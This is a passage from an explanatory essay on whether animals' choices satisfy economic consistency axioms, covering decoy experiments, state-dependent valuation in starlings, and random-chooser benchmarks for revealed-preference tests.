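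The unripe banana may not have been irrelevant, either. Hemingway and colleagues suggest that a wild bat might learn something from unripe fruit about how much banana is, or soon will be, available. That would give it a reason to change its choice between ripe banana and papaya. The rules for menus assume that an option offers nothing except the chance to choose it, which an experimenter cannot easily ensure with a wild animal.

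Other researchers have used "phantom" decoys, which the animal can see but not obtain. Because the animal cannot choose a phantom, the decoy cannot draw random choices away from the other options. In the 2026 preprint *Phantom decoys cause irrational choice in lizards*, Szabo, Behrmann and colleagues tested bearded dragons, an Australian lizard. They first adjusted the amounts of two vegetables until a lizard chose each about equally often. They then put four pieces of its favourite under a clear dish between the two portions.

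Nine of 12 lizards shifted their choices towards the less preferred vegetable and three towards the favourite. Szabo and colleagues' statistical model supports an overall shift away from the favourite. The change in all 12 lizards is weaker evidence than it seems, because each had only six trials with the decoy, and a lizard with no preference would split six choices evenly only 31 per cent of the time.

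Szabo and colleagues explain the shift by reactance, the psychological theory that people resist an option they feel pushed to take. A simpler possibility is that the lizards learned from failure. All of them tried to eat the food under the dish, and a lizard that has just bitten plastic while reaching for sweet potato may turn to the carrot. Its choice would then depend on recent experience with a food and would not require comparing the three portions.

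Phantom decoys have had mixed effects in mammals. Szabo and colleagues cite an experiment in which unavailable high-quality chicken shifted cats' choices from fish towards chicken, the opposite of what most of the lizards did. Wild swamp wallabies in *To eat, or not to eat* inspected the available foods more when a decoy was present, but their choice of food shifted only weakly, and in only one of two trials. Mice responded to an unavailable food in *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, so they are not as consistent in every setting as they were at the water spouts.

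### A slime mould with three oat dishes

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends most of its life as one large cell with many nuclei. It has no brain or nerves. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported that a decoy can change the mould's choices. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes their experiment.

Latty and Beekman gave slime moulds a choice between a food source with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and one with 5 per cent oatmeal under bright light, which damages slime moulds. The slime moulds moved towards each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third source with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, few slime moulds chose it, but 80 per cent now went to the 3 per cent source and only about 20 per cent to the brightly lit one.

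The decoy was as dark as the 3 per cent source and had less food, so the 3 per cent source was plainly better. The lit source had more food than the decoy but also more light. The slime moulds therefore moved in the direction of the human attraction effect, which the hummingbirds had not done. And since the 3 per cent source went from about half of the choices to 80 per cent, they broke regularity and not just the constant-ratio rule. The effect appeared in slime moulds that Latty and Beekman had starved, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*

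A slime mould moves by contracting rhythmically, which pushes fluid back and forth inside it. Each part contracts faster when it touches food and slower in bright light, and also responds to the rhythm of neighbouring parts. The cell flows towards the places where these combined effects are strongest. The third food source can therefore affect where the rest of the cell goes even if no part registers all three.

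Like the mice, slime moulds do better when only one attribute varies. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, reports that they consistently choose the better of two options that differ only in food concentration, temperature or light.

### Consistent colonies, inconsistent ants

Ant colonies have no central decider, yet they have passed a test like the one the slime moulds failed. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt studied the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, whose colonies of 50 to 200 ants can live inside a single nutshell and move together when their nest is damaged. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, they gave 26 colonies a choice between two artificial nests. One was dark inside, which suggests thick walls, but had a wide entrance, which would be hard to defend. The other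 had a small entrance but a bright interior. About half the colonies chose each nest.

Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest with a small entrance and an even brighter interior. The decoys had no effect on the colonies' choice between the original two nests. With only 26 colonies, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a null result is convincing only if the same test can detect inconsistent choices.

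*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared how lone *Temnothorax* ants and whole colonies made the same difficult choice between two nests. Lone ants switched their preference depending on which unattractive decoy they had experienced. Colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

The difference seems to come from how colonies gather information. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes the process. When a nest is damaged, scouts search for new sites. A scout that finds a suitable one leads a nestmate there, and the recruit inspects the site for itself before deciding whether to recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better nests, so those nests fill faster. Once enough ants are inside (a quorum), the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and start carrying the rest of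 the colony.

Pratt argues that colonies are consistent because most ants know only one nest and so cannot make a misleading comparison. Suppose 60 scouts are equally likely to find any nest, and each scout that finds nest A brings three recruits an hour, while each that finds nest B brings two. With two nests, 30 scouts find each, and they bring 90 recruits an hour to A and 60 to B. If a decoy nest is added, 20 scouts find each nest, and they bring 60 recruits an hour to A and 40 to B. The ratio is still three to two, because each scout at A or B recruits at the same rate as before. A lone ant has to visit the nests itself, so what it finds in the decoy can affect how it judges the others.

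Colonies still take account of the alternatives, rejecting a mediocre nest when a good one is available and accepting it when the other is worse. They can do this without any ant comparing the nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models scouts that recruit other ants to a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. Scouts leave poor nests sooner and end up in better ones, so the colony tends to choose well.

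Differences between ants can help too. If each ant has its own standard for what is good enough, more ants will accept a better option than a worse one, so a majority will choose correctly even though each ant can only accept or refuse. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) found evidence of such varied standards in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*.

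The time that ants take to choose also suggests that colonies and lone ants decide differently. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* notes that lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, as expected if they compare the two. Colonies take less time in that case. The same paper reports that colonies do better than individuals on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one.

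### When followers attract followers

Slime moulds also combine the responses of many parts, so distributing a decision does not by itself make it consistent. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, offer an explanation for the difference based on positive feedback, in which an option attracts more support as its support grows. Their model has the form

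dCᵢ/dt = φFᵢ − νCᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the commitment to option i, φ is the number of individuals choosing per unit of time, Fᵢ is the fraction of them that choose i, and ν is the rate at which individuals abandon an option. The feedback comes from Fᵢ, which depends on how many individuals are already committed to each option.

A simplified case shows why the number of options matters. A group of 25 chooses between equally good options, and its members keep leaving and choosing again. Each option attracts members in proportion to 10 plus the number already there when feedback is weak, and in proportion to the square of that sum when feedback is strong.

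| Feedback | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12.5 and 12.5 | About 8 each |
| Strong | 20 and 5 | About 8 each |

With strong feedback and two options, any small lead grows until the larger following reaches 20. At that point the two options attract members in proportion to 30² and 15², or four to one, which keeps the division at 20 and 5. A third option spreads the group so thinly that no following gets large enough for its lead to keep growing. If one of the original two were slightly better, it would usually be the one to gain a large lead, so its advantage over the other would depend on how many options there were. The group would then break the constant-ratio rule even though no option's quality had changed.

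In Nicolis and colleagues' simulations, the level of φ that led to the best decisions rose with the number of options, so a group at the best level for four options can choose badly between two. When one of three options was slightly better than the others, it attracted 36 per cent of the group at one level of φ and 96 per cent at another.

Nicolis and colleagues suggest that slime moulds choose inconsistently because the tubes they build between food sources create strong feedback, while ants choose consistently because leading nestmates one at a time creates weak feedback. This account of the ants is incomplete, because their switch to carrying nestmates depends sharply on how many ants are already in the nest, and that kind of response produces inconsistency in the model. Nicolis and colleagues acknowledge the switch but treat the ants' feedback as weak for a rough comparison.

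The model also does not fully explain how the slime moulds responded to the decoy in Latty and Beekman's experiment. It proves that, in theory, positive feedback can make a group inconsistent, and it predicts that adding a food source can change how strongly the slime mould favours one of the others. But the slime moulds in the experiment had no overall preference between the original two sources, and the decoy moved them towards the one it most resembled. Nothing in the model makes an option benefit from being similar to another.

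### Does a bigger brain make choices more consistent?

Consistency does not come with a more powerful brain. Decoys sway people, lone ants and slime moulds, but the ant colonies, which have no brain of their own, ignored them. Consistency does not depend on having a single decision-maker either, since a lone ant was less consistent than a colony of the same kind of ants. The comparison between lone ants and colonies is the most useful one because both chose among the same nests, whereas tests on different species usually differ in their options, rewards and amount of training.

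Closely related species can also differ. The frog-eating bat belongs to the same family as the Jamaican fruit bat and often lives in the same forests, but decoys did not affect its choices among frog calls, and its choices of food were transitive. Hemingway and colleagues suggest that the cause may be diet, or the difference between hunting moving prey and feeding on stationary fruit. Both explanations are guesses, because the comparison involves only two species and their tasks were quite different. Results can vary even within a species. Hummingbirds' preferences changed with the available options when flowers differed in nectar volume and concentration, but not when they differed in length.

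*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes roundworms that preferred one attractive smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A population can produce such a cycle even if every member is consistent. If a third of the worms rank the smells ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, two thirds will choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. The researchers ruled out this explanation and traced the cycle to how smells affect one another inside individual sensory neurons.

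This possibility also matters for colonies, because a group whose members are each consistent can still vote for A over B, B over C and C over A, and a colony of inconsistent ants can choose consistently. We therefore cannot infer from a colony's choices how its ants rank nests, or from an ant's choices what its colony will do. These tests measure how a chooser combines information, but they cannot show whether a consistent colony has preferences of its own. The ant colony chooses consistently because most of its members never see the decoy, and an ant that has seen it would need a better rule for comparing nests to be as consistent.

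## Whether apparent irrationality disappears once the animal's state is counted

An animal has to learn what each option on a menu contains by consuming it, usually many times, whereas an experimenter can tell a person. As a result, a richer menu leaves the animal less hungry than a poorer one. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) that this difference in hunger could explain some of the decoy effects in animals. Similarly, a diner can prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later without being inconsistent, because the diner's appetite changes between the choices.

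The hummingbirds that favoured the competitor flower more strongly when a decoy was present may be a similar case. The decoy was the poorest flower, so a bird that chose decoys a fifth of the time and split its other choices evenly would have taken in roughly 6 per cent less energy per second of feeding. A hungrier bird had more reason to favour the competitor, which was the richest flower.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment by Tom Waite on gray jays. One group of jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while a second group made 25 choices between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay should feel less safe. The second group took the three raisins more often. Waite attributed this to a cognitive bias, but by then the first group had stored about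 62 raisins per bird and the second only 25, so the second group may have had more to gain from a large reward. Both reinterpretations are guesses, because neither experiment measured or controlled how well supplied the birds were.

### Removing the difference in hunger

To test the idea, Schuck-Paim and colleagues had starlings peck coloured keys that each gave a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. Two options, the focal pair, offered the same amount of food per second of delay, and the two decoys offered half that rate.

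| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per minute, including the 60-second gap between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large focal option | 5 | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Small focal option | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

The large decoy is a slower version of the large focal option, and the small decoy is a smaller version of the small one. If starlings judge options by comparing them, each decoy should make the similar focal option more attractive. But the large decoy provides four times as much food per minute as the small one, so a bird that trains with it will be less hungry.

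The researchers separated these two effects in three experiments. In the first, ten birds had no decoys but received free food in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. In the second, six birds trained with the large decoy in one treatment and the small decoy in the other. In the third, another six birds did the same, but extra feeding made their intake equal in both treatments. The table compares how strongly the birds preferred the large focal option to the small one in the two treatments.

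| Decoys | Did intake differ? | Preference for the large focal option | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Stronger when intake was low | F(1,8) = 12.1, p < 0.008 |
| Present in training | Yes | Tended to be stronger when intake was low | F(1,4) = 7.4, p = 0.06 |
| Present in training | No | No detectable difference | F(1,4) = 0.2, p = 0.677 |

The first row is good evidence that intake alone can shift a preference. The evidence that extra feeding removed the decoy effect is weaker. The effect had narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold to begin with, each group had only six birds, and the researchers tested each group separately instead of comparing the two. A difference between p = 0.06 and p = 0.677 could easily arise by chance.

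A better test compares choices within a single treatment. In every session, the birds sometimes chose between the two focal keys and sometimes among all three, including the decoy, and their food intake was the same for both kinds of choice. If seeing a decoy changes how a bird values the other options, its preference between them should change when the decoy is present. Preferences with and without the decoy did not differ significantly in either group (all p > 0.1).

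The researchers then compared two-key choices from one treatment with three-key choices from the other, so that hunger varied along with the menu. The birds without extra feeding now seemed to break both regularity (F(1,4) = 7.8, p = 0.049) and the constant-ratio rule (F(1,4) = 9.2, p = 0.039). They chose the small focal option more often when the large decoy was present, the opposite of what the comparison theory predicts.

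Hungry birds chose the better of the two options more reliably than well-fed birds, but hunger did not reverse their ranking. Perhaps a mistake matters less to a well-fed bird, or a well-fed bird is less attentive. Birds without extra feeding were slower to start pecking in the treatment with the large decoy. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports a similar pattern in monkeys, whose choices were more consistent when they were hungry, though their preference scores seemed stable.

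### Hunger at the time of learning

Hunger can also affect choices long after it has passed. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, review experiments on what they call state-dependent valuation learning. An animal learns the value of an option from the benefit it gets at the time, so food it first finds when hungry later seems better than the same food first found when nearly full.

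In one of these experiments, starlings learned to use one key while hungry and another after a meal. When both keys gave food after 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the one they had learned while hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test. This preference weakened as the experimenters lengthened the delay on the preferred key, and it disappeared at 17.5 seconds, so having learned the key while hungry offset about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting.

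A University of Oxford news release, *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), reports that starlings may choose a key with a 15-second wait over one with a 10-second wait, even while showing that they know both delays precisely. The release also describes an experiment in which locusts ate peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry, and later preferred the peppermint. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours, so it did not depend on which flavour tastes better to a locust.

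Researchers have found the same effect in pigeons and fish. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reproduces it with simulated animals that learn more from a reward when they are deprived. Effort has a similar effect. According to *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, starlings that had made 16 short flights to earn one reward and four to earn an identical one later preferred the signal for the reward that had taken 16. But Kacelnik and colleagues report no such preference when the rewards differed in waiting time instead of flights.

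The effects of an animal's current state and its learning history can be hard to tell apart, but Kuo and Chiao (2020) separate them with a control in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*. Cuttlefish normally preferred two shrimps to one. After six trials in which they received a small reward for choosing one shrimp over none, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Other cuttlefish ate six small shrimps without making any choices and still preferred two, so a fuller stomach did not explain the change.

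These results complicate the idea that counting an animal's state makes its choices consistent. A starling in the final test is equally hungry whichever key it pecks, so its current hunger cannot explain why it may choose the key that delivers the same meal more slowly. We can make the choice consistent only by treating "food from the key I learned when hungry" as a different good from "food from the other key".

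A starling's preference for an option can also depend on which other option it learned about in the same setting. In one experiment, starlings learned about keys with delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and keys with delays of 10 and 20 seconds in another, always meeting one key at a time. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* reports that when they later chose between the two 10-second keys, they took the one from the setting with the 20-second key 69.7 per cent of the time. They still preferred 5 seconds to 10 about four times out of five, so they had learned something about the actual delays as well as how the keys ranked in each setting. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that starlings form values when they learn about options, not when they choose between them.

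### When the menu carries news

An animal's choices can form a cycle even if its hunger never changes and it always maximises its rate of food gain. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) prove this with a model in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that the model assumes the options available now indicate which options are likely soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

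In a simplified example, a forager has ten minutes to feed and can eat one of three kinds of fruit. It spends any remaining time gathering other food, at half a unit a minute in a poor place and one unit a minute in a rich place. Fruit C grows in every rich place and in no poor one.

| Fruit | Food in the fruit | Time to eat it | Total in a poor place | Total in a rich place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
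| A | 10 units | 10 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 units | 2 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| C | 6 units | 5 minutes | – | 11 |

If the forager finds only A and B, the absence of C means the place is poor, so it should take A. If it finds B and C, the place is rich and it should take B. If it finds A and C, it should take C. So it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and every choice brings the most food available. With all three fruits present, it should take B. Adding C to A and B therefore raises B's share of choices from 0 to 100 per cent, which violates regularity.

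In the published model, options can disappear or reappear while the animal is deciding, but the reasoning is similar. Hemingway and colleagues rely on the same idea in their suggestion about the fruit bats and unripe banana.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News (*Why 'irrational' choices can be rational*, 2014) that the choices only seem to violate the axioms because there are really more than three options. A in a poor place and A in a rich place are different options, since the forager gives up more by taking A in the rich place. This is correct, but an observer who sees only the fruit cannot tell the two apart. Tanya Latty, who ran the slime mould experiment, suggested training animals to forage for items that have different chances of disappearing and reappearing. If an animal's choices formed a cycle when C predicted better foraging but not when C predicted nothing, the model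 would explain its behaviour. Without such evidence, the model proves only that a cycle can be the best policy, not that the bees or jays chose in cycles for this reason.

### Starlings that give up food for useless information

Starlings can also be very consistent. In 2013 researchers from the same laboratory trained starlings with five options that differed in delay, or six that differed in the probability of food, and then let them choose from sets of two and three. Their choices satisfied strong transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives. But like the mice at the water spouts, they only had to compare options on one attribute.

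*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports a choice by laboratory starlings that looks much less sensible. Six birds chose between a key that brought food 20 per cent of the time and one that brought it 50 per cent of the time, with a 10-second wait for the outcome on either key. On the 20 per cent key, a colour showed at once whether food was coming, while the colours on the 50 per cent key carried no information. The birds could do nothing with the information, yet they chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time, giving up 60 per cent of the food they could have had.

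The birds chose the informative key just as strongly when its chance of food fell to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the average preference was still about 75 per cent, though the birds varied so much that this did not differ significantly from an even split. They abandoned the key only when it never gave food. They also knew what the colours meant. When they could choose between colours directly, they took the colour that signalled certain food over the uninformative ones more than 80 per cent of the time, and the colour that signalled no food less than 6 per cent.

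Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the bird to a predator that gives up a chase once its prey is sure to escape. In the wild, such an animal loses no time after bad news because it can hunt elsewhere. Suppose a starling chooses the informative key 100 times. It gets 20 rewards and waits 1,000 seconds, but 800 of those seconds follow bad news. If those 800 seconds don't count, it waits 10 seconds per reward, compared with 20 seconds on the other key.

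This account predicts that the preference will disappear if the bird learns the outcome only at the end of the wait. When the experimenters moved the informative colours to the end, another group of birds chose the richer key almost every time. A further group saw a colour when no food was coming but none when food was coming. These birds preferred the richer key at first but came to choose the informative key about 98 per cent of the time, so the preference does not depend on the excitement of seeing a colour that signals food.

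In the same paper, Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the preference would maximise food if birds could use the information. But this holds only if the next opportunity comes within about 3 seconds, and the experiment had 25 seconds between trials. With that gap, a bird that could leave immediately after bad news would get 20 rewards in 2,700 seconds from 100 choices of the informative key, compared with 50 rewards in 3,500 seconds from 100 choices of the other key. The explanation therefore also requires starlings to ignore the time between trials. The researchers argue that they do, because that time is the same for every option and so does not affect how the birds learn to value one relative to another.

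### What makes a redescription honest

The problem with saying that the starlings are consistently satisfying a taste for early information is that we can always find some preference that makes choices consistent. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but an apple when there are equal numbers of each. These choices conflict if the options are "mango" and "apple", but not if the person thinks it rude to take the last fruit of a kind, because "an apple" and "the last apple" are then different options.

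Distinguishing options by the animal's state removes every inconsistency if we carry it far enough. If we treat each fruit on each occasion as a separate option, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can contradict each other. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the animal took and 0 to everything it left will then fit any behaviour, including random pecking, but we can't use it to predict the next choice.

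The redescription needs evidence other than the choice it is meant to explain. We should be able to measure the state separately, for example by recording how much an animal has eaten. The choice should change when we change the state and keep the menu fixed, but not when we change only the menu. The description should also predict choices that nobody used to construct it. We could test the manners explanation by checking whether the person also leaves the last biscuit, and whether they take the last apple when nobody is watching.

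The 2004 starling experiments largely meet these conditions, despite the small groups. The researchers controlled the birds' intake and used the experiment without decoys to predict the direction of the shift in the others. That prediction matters because hunger does not always affect choices in the same way. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that hungrier animals have chosen larger, later rewards more often in some studies and less often in others. Someone who appeals to hunger only after seeing the result could therefore explain a shift in either direction. The explanations for the hummingbirds and jays have this weakness. To test the hummingbird explanation, an experimenter could give the birds enough extra nectar to equalise their intake with and without the decoy.

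The same standards can also support the conclusion that an inconsistency is real. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, the researchers expected the mechanism behind the roundworms' circular preferences to produce a decoy effect too. When the third option was a neutral liquid, worms preferred one smell to a second by about two to one. When a third smell replaced the liquid, only about 10 per cent of the worms chose it, but the rest now preferred the second smell to the first by about two to one. The mechanism predicts this reversal, but the worms' choices are still inconsistent. These standards also apply when someone treats the wording of a prompt as part of a language model's state.

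Some biologists question whether economic consistency is the right standard. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* argues that natural selection does not follow principles of coherence, so a choice that breaks the axioms may still serve the animal's fitness. That may be true, but a rule's usefulness in the wild does not show that the animal ranks the outcomes the rule produces. The starlings' liking for information, for example, may come from such a rule.

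Adding the animal's state to the description of a preference makes the preference narrower, even when the evidence supports the addition. The claim that a starling prefers the large reward applies to every choice between the two focal options. If the claim is instead that the starling prefers the large reward more strongly when it has eaten little, we also need to know what it has eaten to know what to expect. Each added condition also leaves fewer pairs of choices that could contradict each other, which makes the axioms easier to satisfy.

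## What random choosers can reproduce

Some consistency tests are so easy that an animal could pass them without ranking anything. The economist Gary Becker made this point about people in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Peck (2004) explains that Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer, one who keeps buying the same things out of inertia and one who picks a bundle at random. Neither responds sensibly to prices, yet Becker showed that market demand curves would still slope down. Becker concludes, in a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational", since the same evidence fits both descriptions.

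### Twelve tokens spent at random

In the apples and grapes example, suppose the animal is equally likely to pick any point on its budget line. With 12 tokens and both fruits at 1 token each, it buys between 0 and 12 apples, so over many sessions it averages 6 apples and 6 grapes. After the compensated price cut, with 9 tokens and apples at half price, it buys between 0 and 18 apples and averages 9 apples and 4.5 grapes. The consistent animal in that example chose these same two bundles. If the experimenter cuts the price but leaves the income at 12 tokens, the random chooser averages 12 apples, so its ordinary demand curve slopes down too.

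The chances do not have to be equal, as Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows. If an animal spends a random fraction α of its income M on apples at price p, it buys αM/p apples. Its average purchase is

average apples = (average α) · M/p

The random chooser's average purchase of a good falls when its price rises, whatever the distribution of α, provided that the distribution stays the same. A consumer with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who always spends the same fraction of income on each good, would buy the same amount. The random chooser's averages therefore satisfy WARP, although its individual choices often violate it. An inert animal also passes a compensated test, because it can still afford its old bundle and buys it again.

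The capuchin AG came very close to the random chooser's averages, going from 6.1 pieces of apple a session to 9.0 while still spending about half its discs on apple. A monkey that always gave its disc to the trader on the left would also have spent about half its discs on apple, because the traders kept swapping sides. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AG may have had Cobb-Douglas preferences or paid no attention to prices.

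Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that AG satisfied GARP at p < 0.001, the same level as the other two monkeys. That figure means only that AG's consumption of apple was very unlikely to have fallen, and a monkey choosing traders at random would get a similar result. They therefore tested whether the share of trades for apple had changed. It had for FL (p < 0.001) and NN (p < 0.004), but not for AG (p = 0.966).

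### How often a random chooser fails

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an agent that does not satisfy the axiom. In the apples and grapes example, suppose the animal chooses both bundles at random, with every point on each line equally likely. It violates WARP only if its first bundle has more than 6 apples, which happens half the time, and its second has fewer than 6, which happens a third of the time. The chance of both is one in six, so a random chooser passes five times in six.

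Different prices would not help much. If the new line crosses the old one at a fraction *u* of the way along it, measured in apples, the chance of a violation is less than *u*(1 − *u*), and so less than a quarter. An experimenter does better by waiting for the animal's first choice and drawing the second line through it. If a random chooser first picks 6 apples and 6 grapes, its next choice violates WARP one time in three.

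But researchers usually average an animal's choices over several days to remove noise. This makes a random chooser much harder to detect, because here the noise is the only sign that the animal is choosing at random. The average of five random sessions on the new line is below 6 apples only about 10 per cent of the time, and the average of ten sessions only about 3 per cent.

Experimenters can measure directly how much an animal's choices vary. In the compensated wage test on four pigeons, Kagel and Battalio report that the standard error of a bird's average income over five days was only 1 to 2 per cent of that average. It would be about 26 per cent for a bird that was equally likely to do any amount of work each day. The pigeons were clearly not choosing that way, but a bird that decided at random each second whether to peck would also have steady daily totals.

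Tests of transitivity can be weak for a similar reason. If an animal has no preferences among three options and chance decides which one it picks more often in each pair, six of the eight possible results are transitive.

### More budgets and a graded score

Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* why the placement of the budget lines matters. If two lines do not cross, no pair of choices from them can violate the axioms. If they cross far from the bundles that people choose, violations are possible but unlikely. Adding lines that cross near those bundles gives an inconsistent chooser more chances to contradict itself. With ten separate pairs of lines like the one for apples and grapes, a random chooser would pass every test only 16 per cent of the time.

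In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned Becker's random consumer into a standard benchmark. Researchers simulate many consumers choosing at random on an experiment's budget lines and count how many violate the axiom. Andreoni and colleagues applied this method to two human experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and in the other they chose between larger prizes and better chances of winning.

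| Experiment | Random choosers that violate GARP | People who violated GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75% | 9% |
| Prizes and chances | 91% | 44% |

In both experiments, people were much more consistent than random choosers. Without the simulation, we could not tell whether a 9 per cent failure rate meant that people were consistent or that the test was easy to pass.

Andreoni and colleagues point out that Bronars's method can still mislead, because real subjects do not spread their choices evenly along a budget line. They suggest also creating artificial subjects by combining different people's real choices. In an example with two budget lines, about 12 per cent of uniformly random choosers violate GARP. Among the artificial subjects, 25 per cent violate it if the real choices were close to where the lines cross, and none do if they were not.

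A test that is hard to pass raises the opposite problem, because one small slip counts as a failure. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious violations are by the share of its budget a consumer would have to waste to explain them. Suppose an animal buys 8 apples and 4 grapes at the old prices, then 4 apples and 7 grapes at the new ones. These choices conflict because the animal could have bought the second bundle for 11 of its 12 tokens in the first case, and the first bundle for 8 of its 9 tokens in the second. The conflict disappears if we assume that the animal prefers its choice only to bundles costing less than 11/12 of its budget, so its index is 11/12, or about 0.92. A perfectly consistent animal scores 1.

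Researchers often treat scores above 0.95 as close enough to consistent. In the experiment on dividing money, 59 per cent of random choosers scored below that level, compared with 2 per cent of people. The index is less useful for a single compensated price change. Because the new budget line passes through the old bundle, allowing for even the slightest waste removes any violation, and an animal that moves a long way in the wrong direction still scores 1. To measure how serious an animal's mistakes are, an experimenter needs budget lines that cross at some distance from its choices.

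*Are consumers rational?* reverses the burden of proof by proposing a test that assumes consumers choose at random until there is strong evidence that they come close to maximizing utility. AG would fail such a test.

### Random traders in an auction

Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) extended Becker's idea from consumers to a market. In their double auction, buyers could bid and sellers could name a price at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met or exceeded an asking price. Six of the 12 traders were buyers, each with a private value for the goods, and six were sellers, each with a private cost.

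Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on program trading, where students had to write trading programs and asked their teachers for one to compete against. Gode and Sunder's program was one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to it. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and did not learn.

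Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible. Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that human traders and the random traders both came close to 99 per cent. Random traders that could also bid above their values and ask less than their costs reached about 90 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Sunder writes that the result surprised them so much that they spent months looking for errors in the software.

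An example in Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, shows why avoiding losses is not enough to achieve the largest total gain. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers can each supply one at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is 15, which requires selling the three cheapest units to the three buyers who value them most. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss but the total gain is only 5. The auction makes this outcome unlikely because the highest bid has priority. A buyer who bids at random up to 10 bids 5 on average, while one who bids at random up to 2 averages 1, so the buyers who value the good most tend to trade first.

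Critics accept the high efficiency but dispute the claim that prices converge to equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) shows that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. For example, if every seller has a cost of 50 and sellers outnumber buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask less than 50 and usually ask more, so the average price is higher. Cliff and Bruten found that traders with a simple form of learning came significantly closer to human results.

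Even when the average is right, individual prices can vary widely. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, report that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They also object to Gode and Sunder calling the rule against losses a budget constraint. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but it cannot stop her from paying more than a good is worth to her, because her valuation is private. Refusing such a trade is therefore the buyer's own behaviour. This objection seems right, and Sunder now describes the rule as a weak form of individual rationality. The rule accounts for the difference between about 90 and 99 per cent efficiency.

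Efficiency also depends on the rules of the market. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the original model's assumption that traders can keep drawing new random prices, and finds that avoiding losses is then not enough to make the auction efficient.

A rat in an operant chamber has a real budget, because the levers stop working once it has used up its presses. Doubling the size of a drop also doubles what each press buys, whatever the rat decides. Becker's argument therefore fits the rats better than Gode and Sunder's fits traders. But Becker assumes that his random consumer spends its whole budget, and the chamber does not make a rat use all its presses. The hungry and thirsty rats that left presses unused after a large price change did worse than a random chooser at spending their full budget.

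### Which animal results random choice cannot explain

Kagel and colleagues found that animals' ordinary and compensated demand curves both slope down, but so do a random chooser's. Chen and colleagues compare the early work on rats and pigeons to Becker's paper because that early work showed that price theory holds for agents of very different sophistication. To learn about the animals themselves, we need results that would differ if the animals spent a fixed share of their budget at random.

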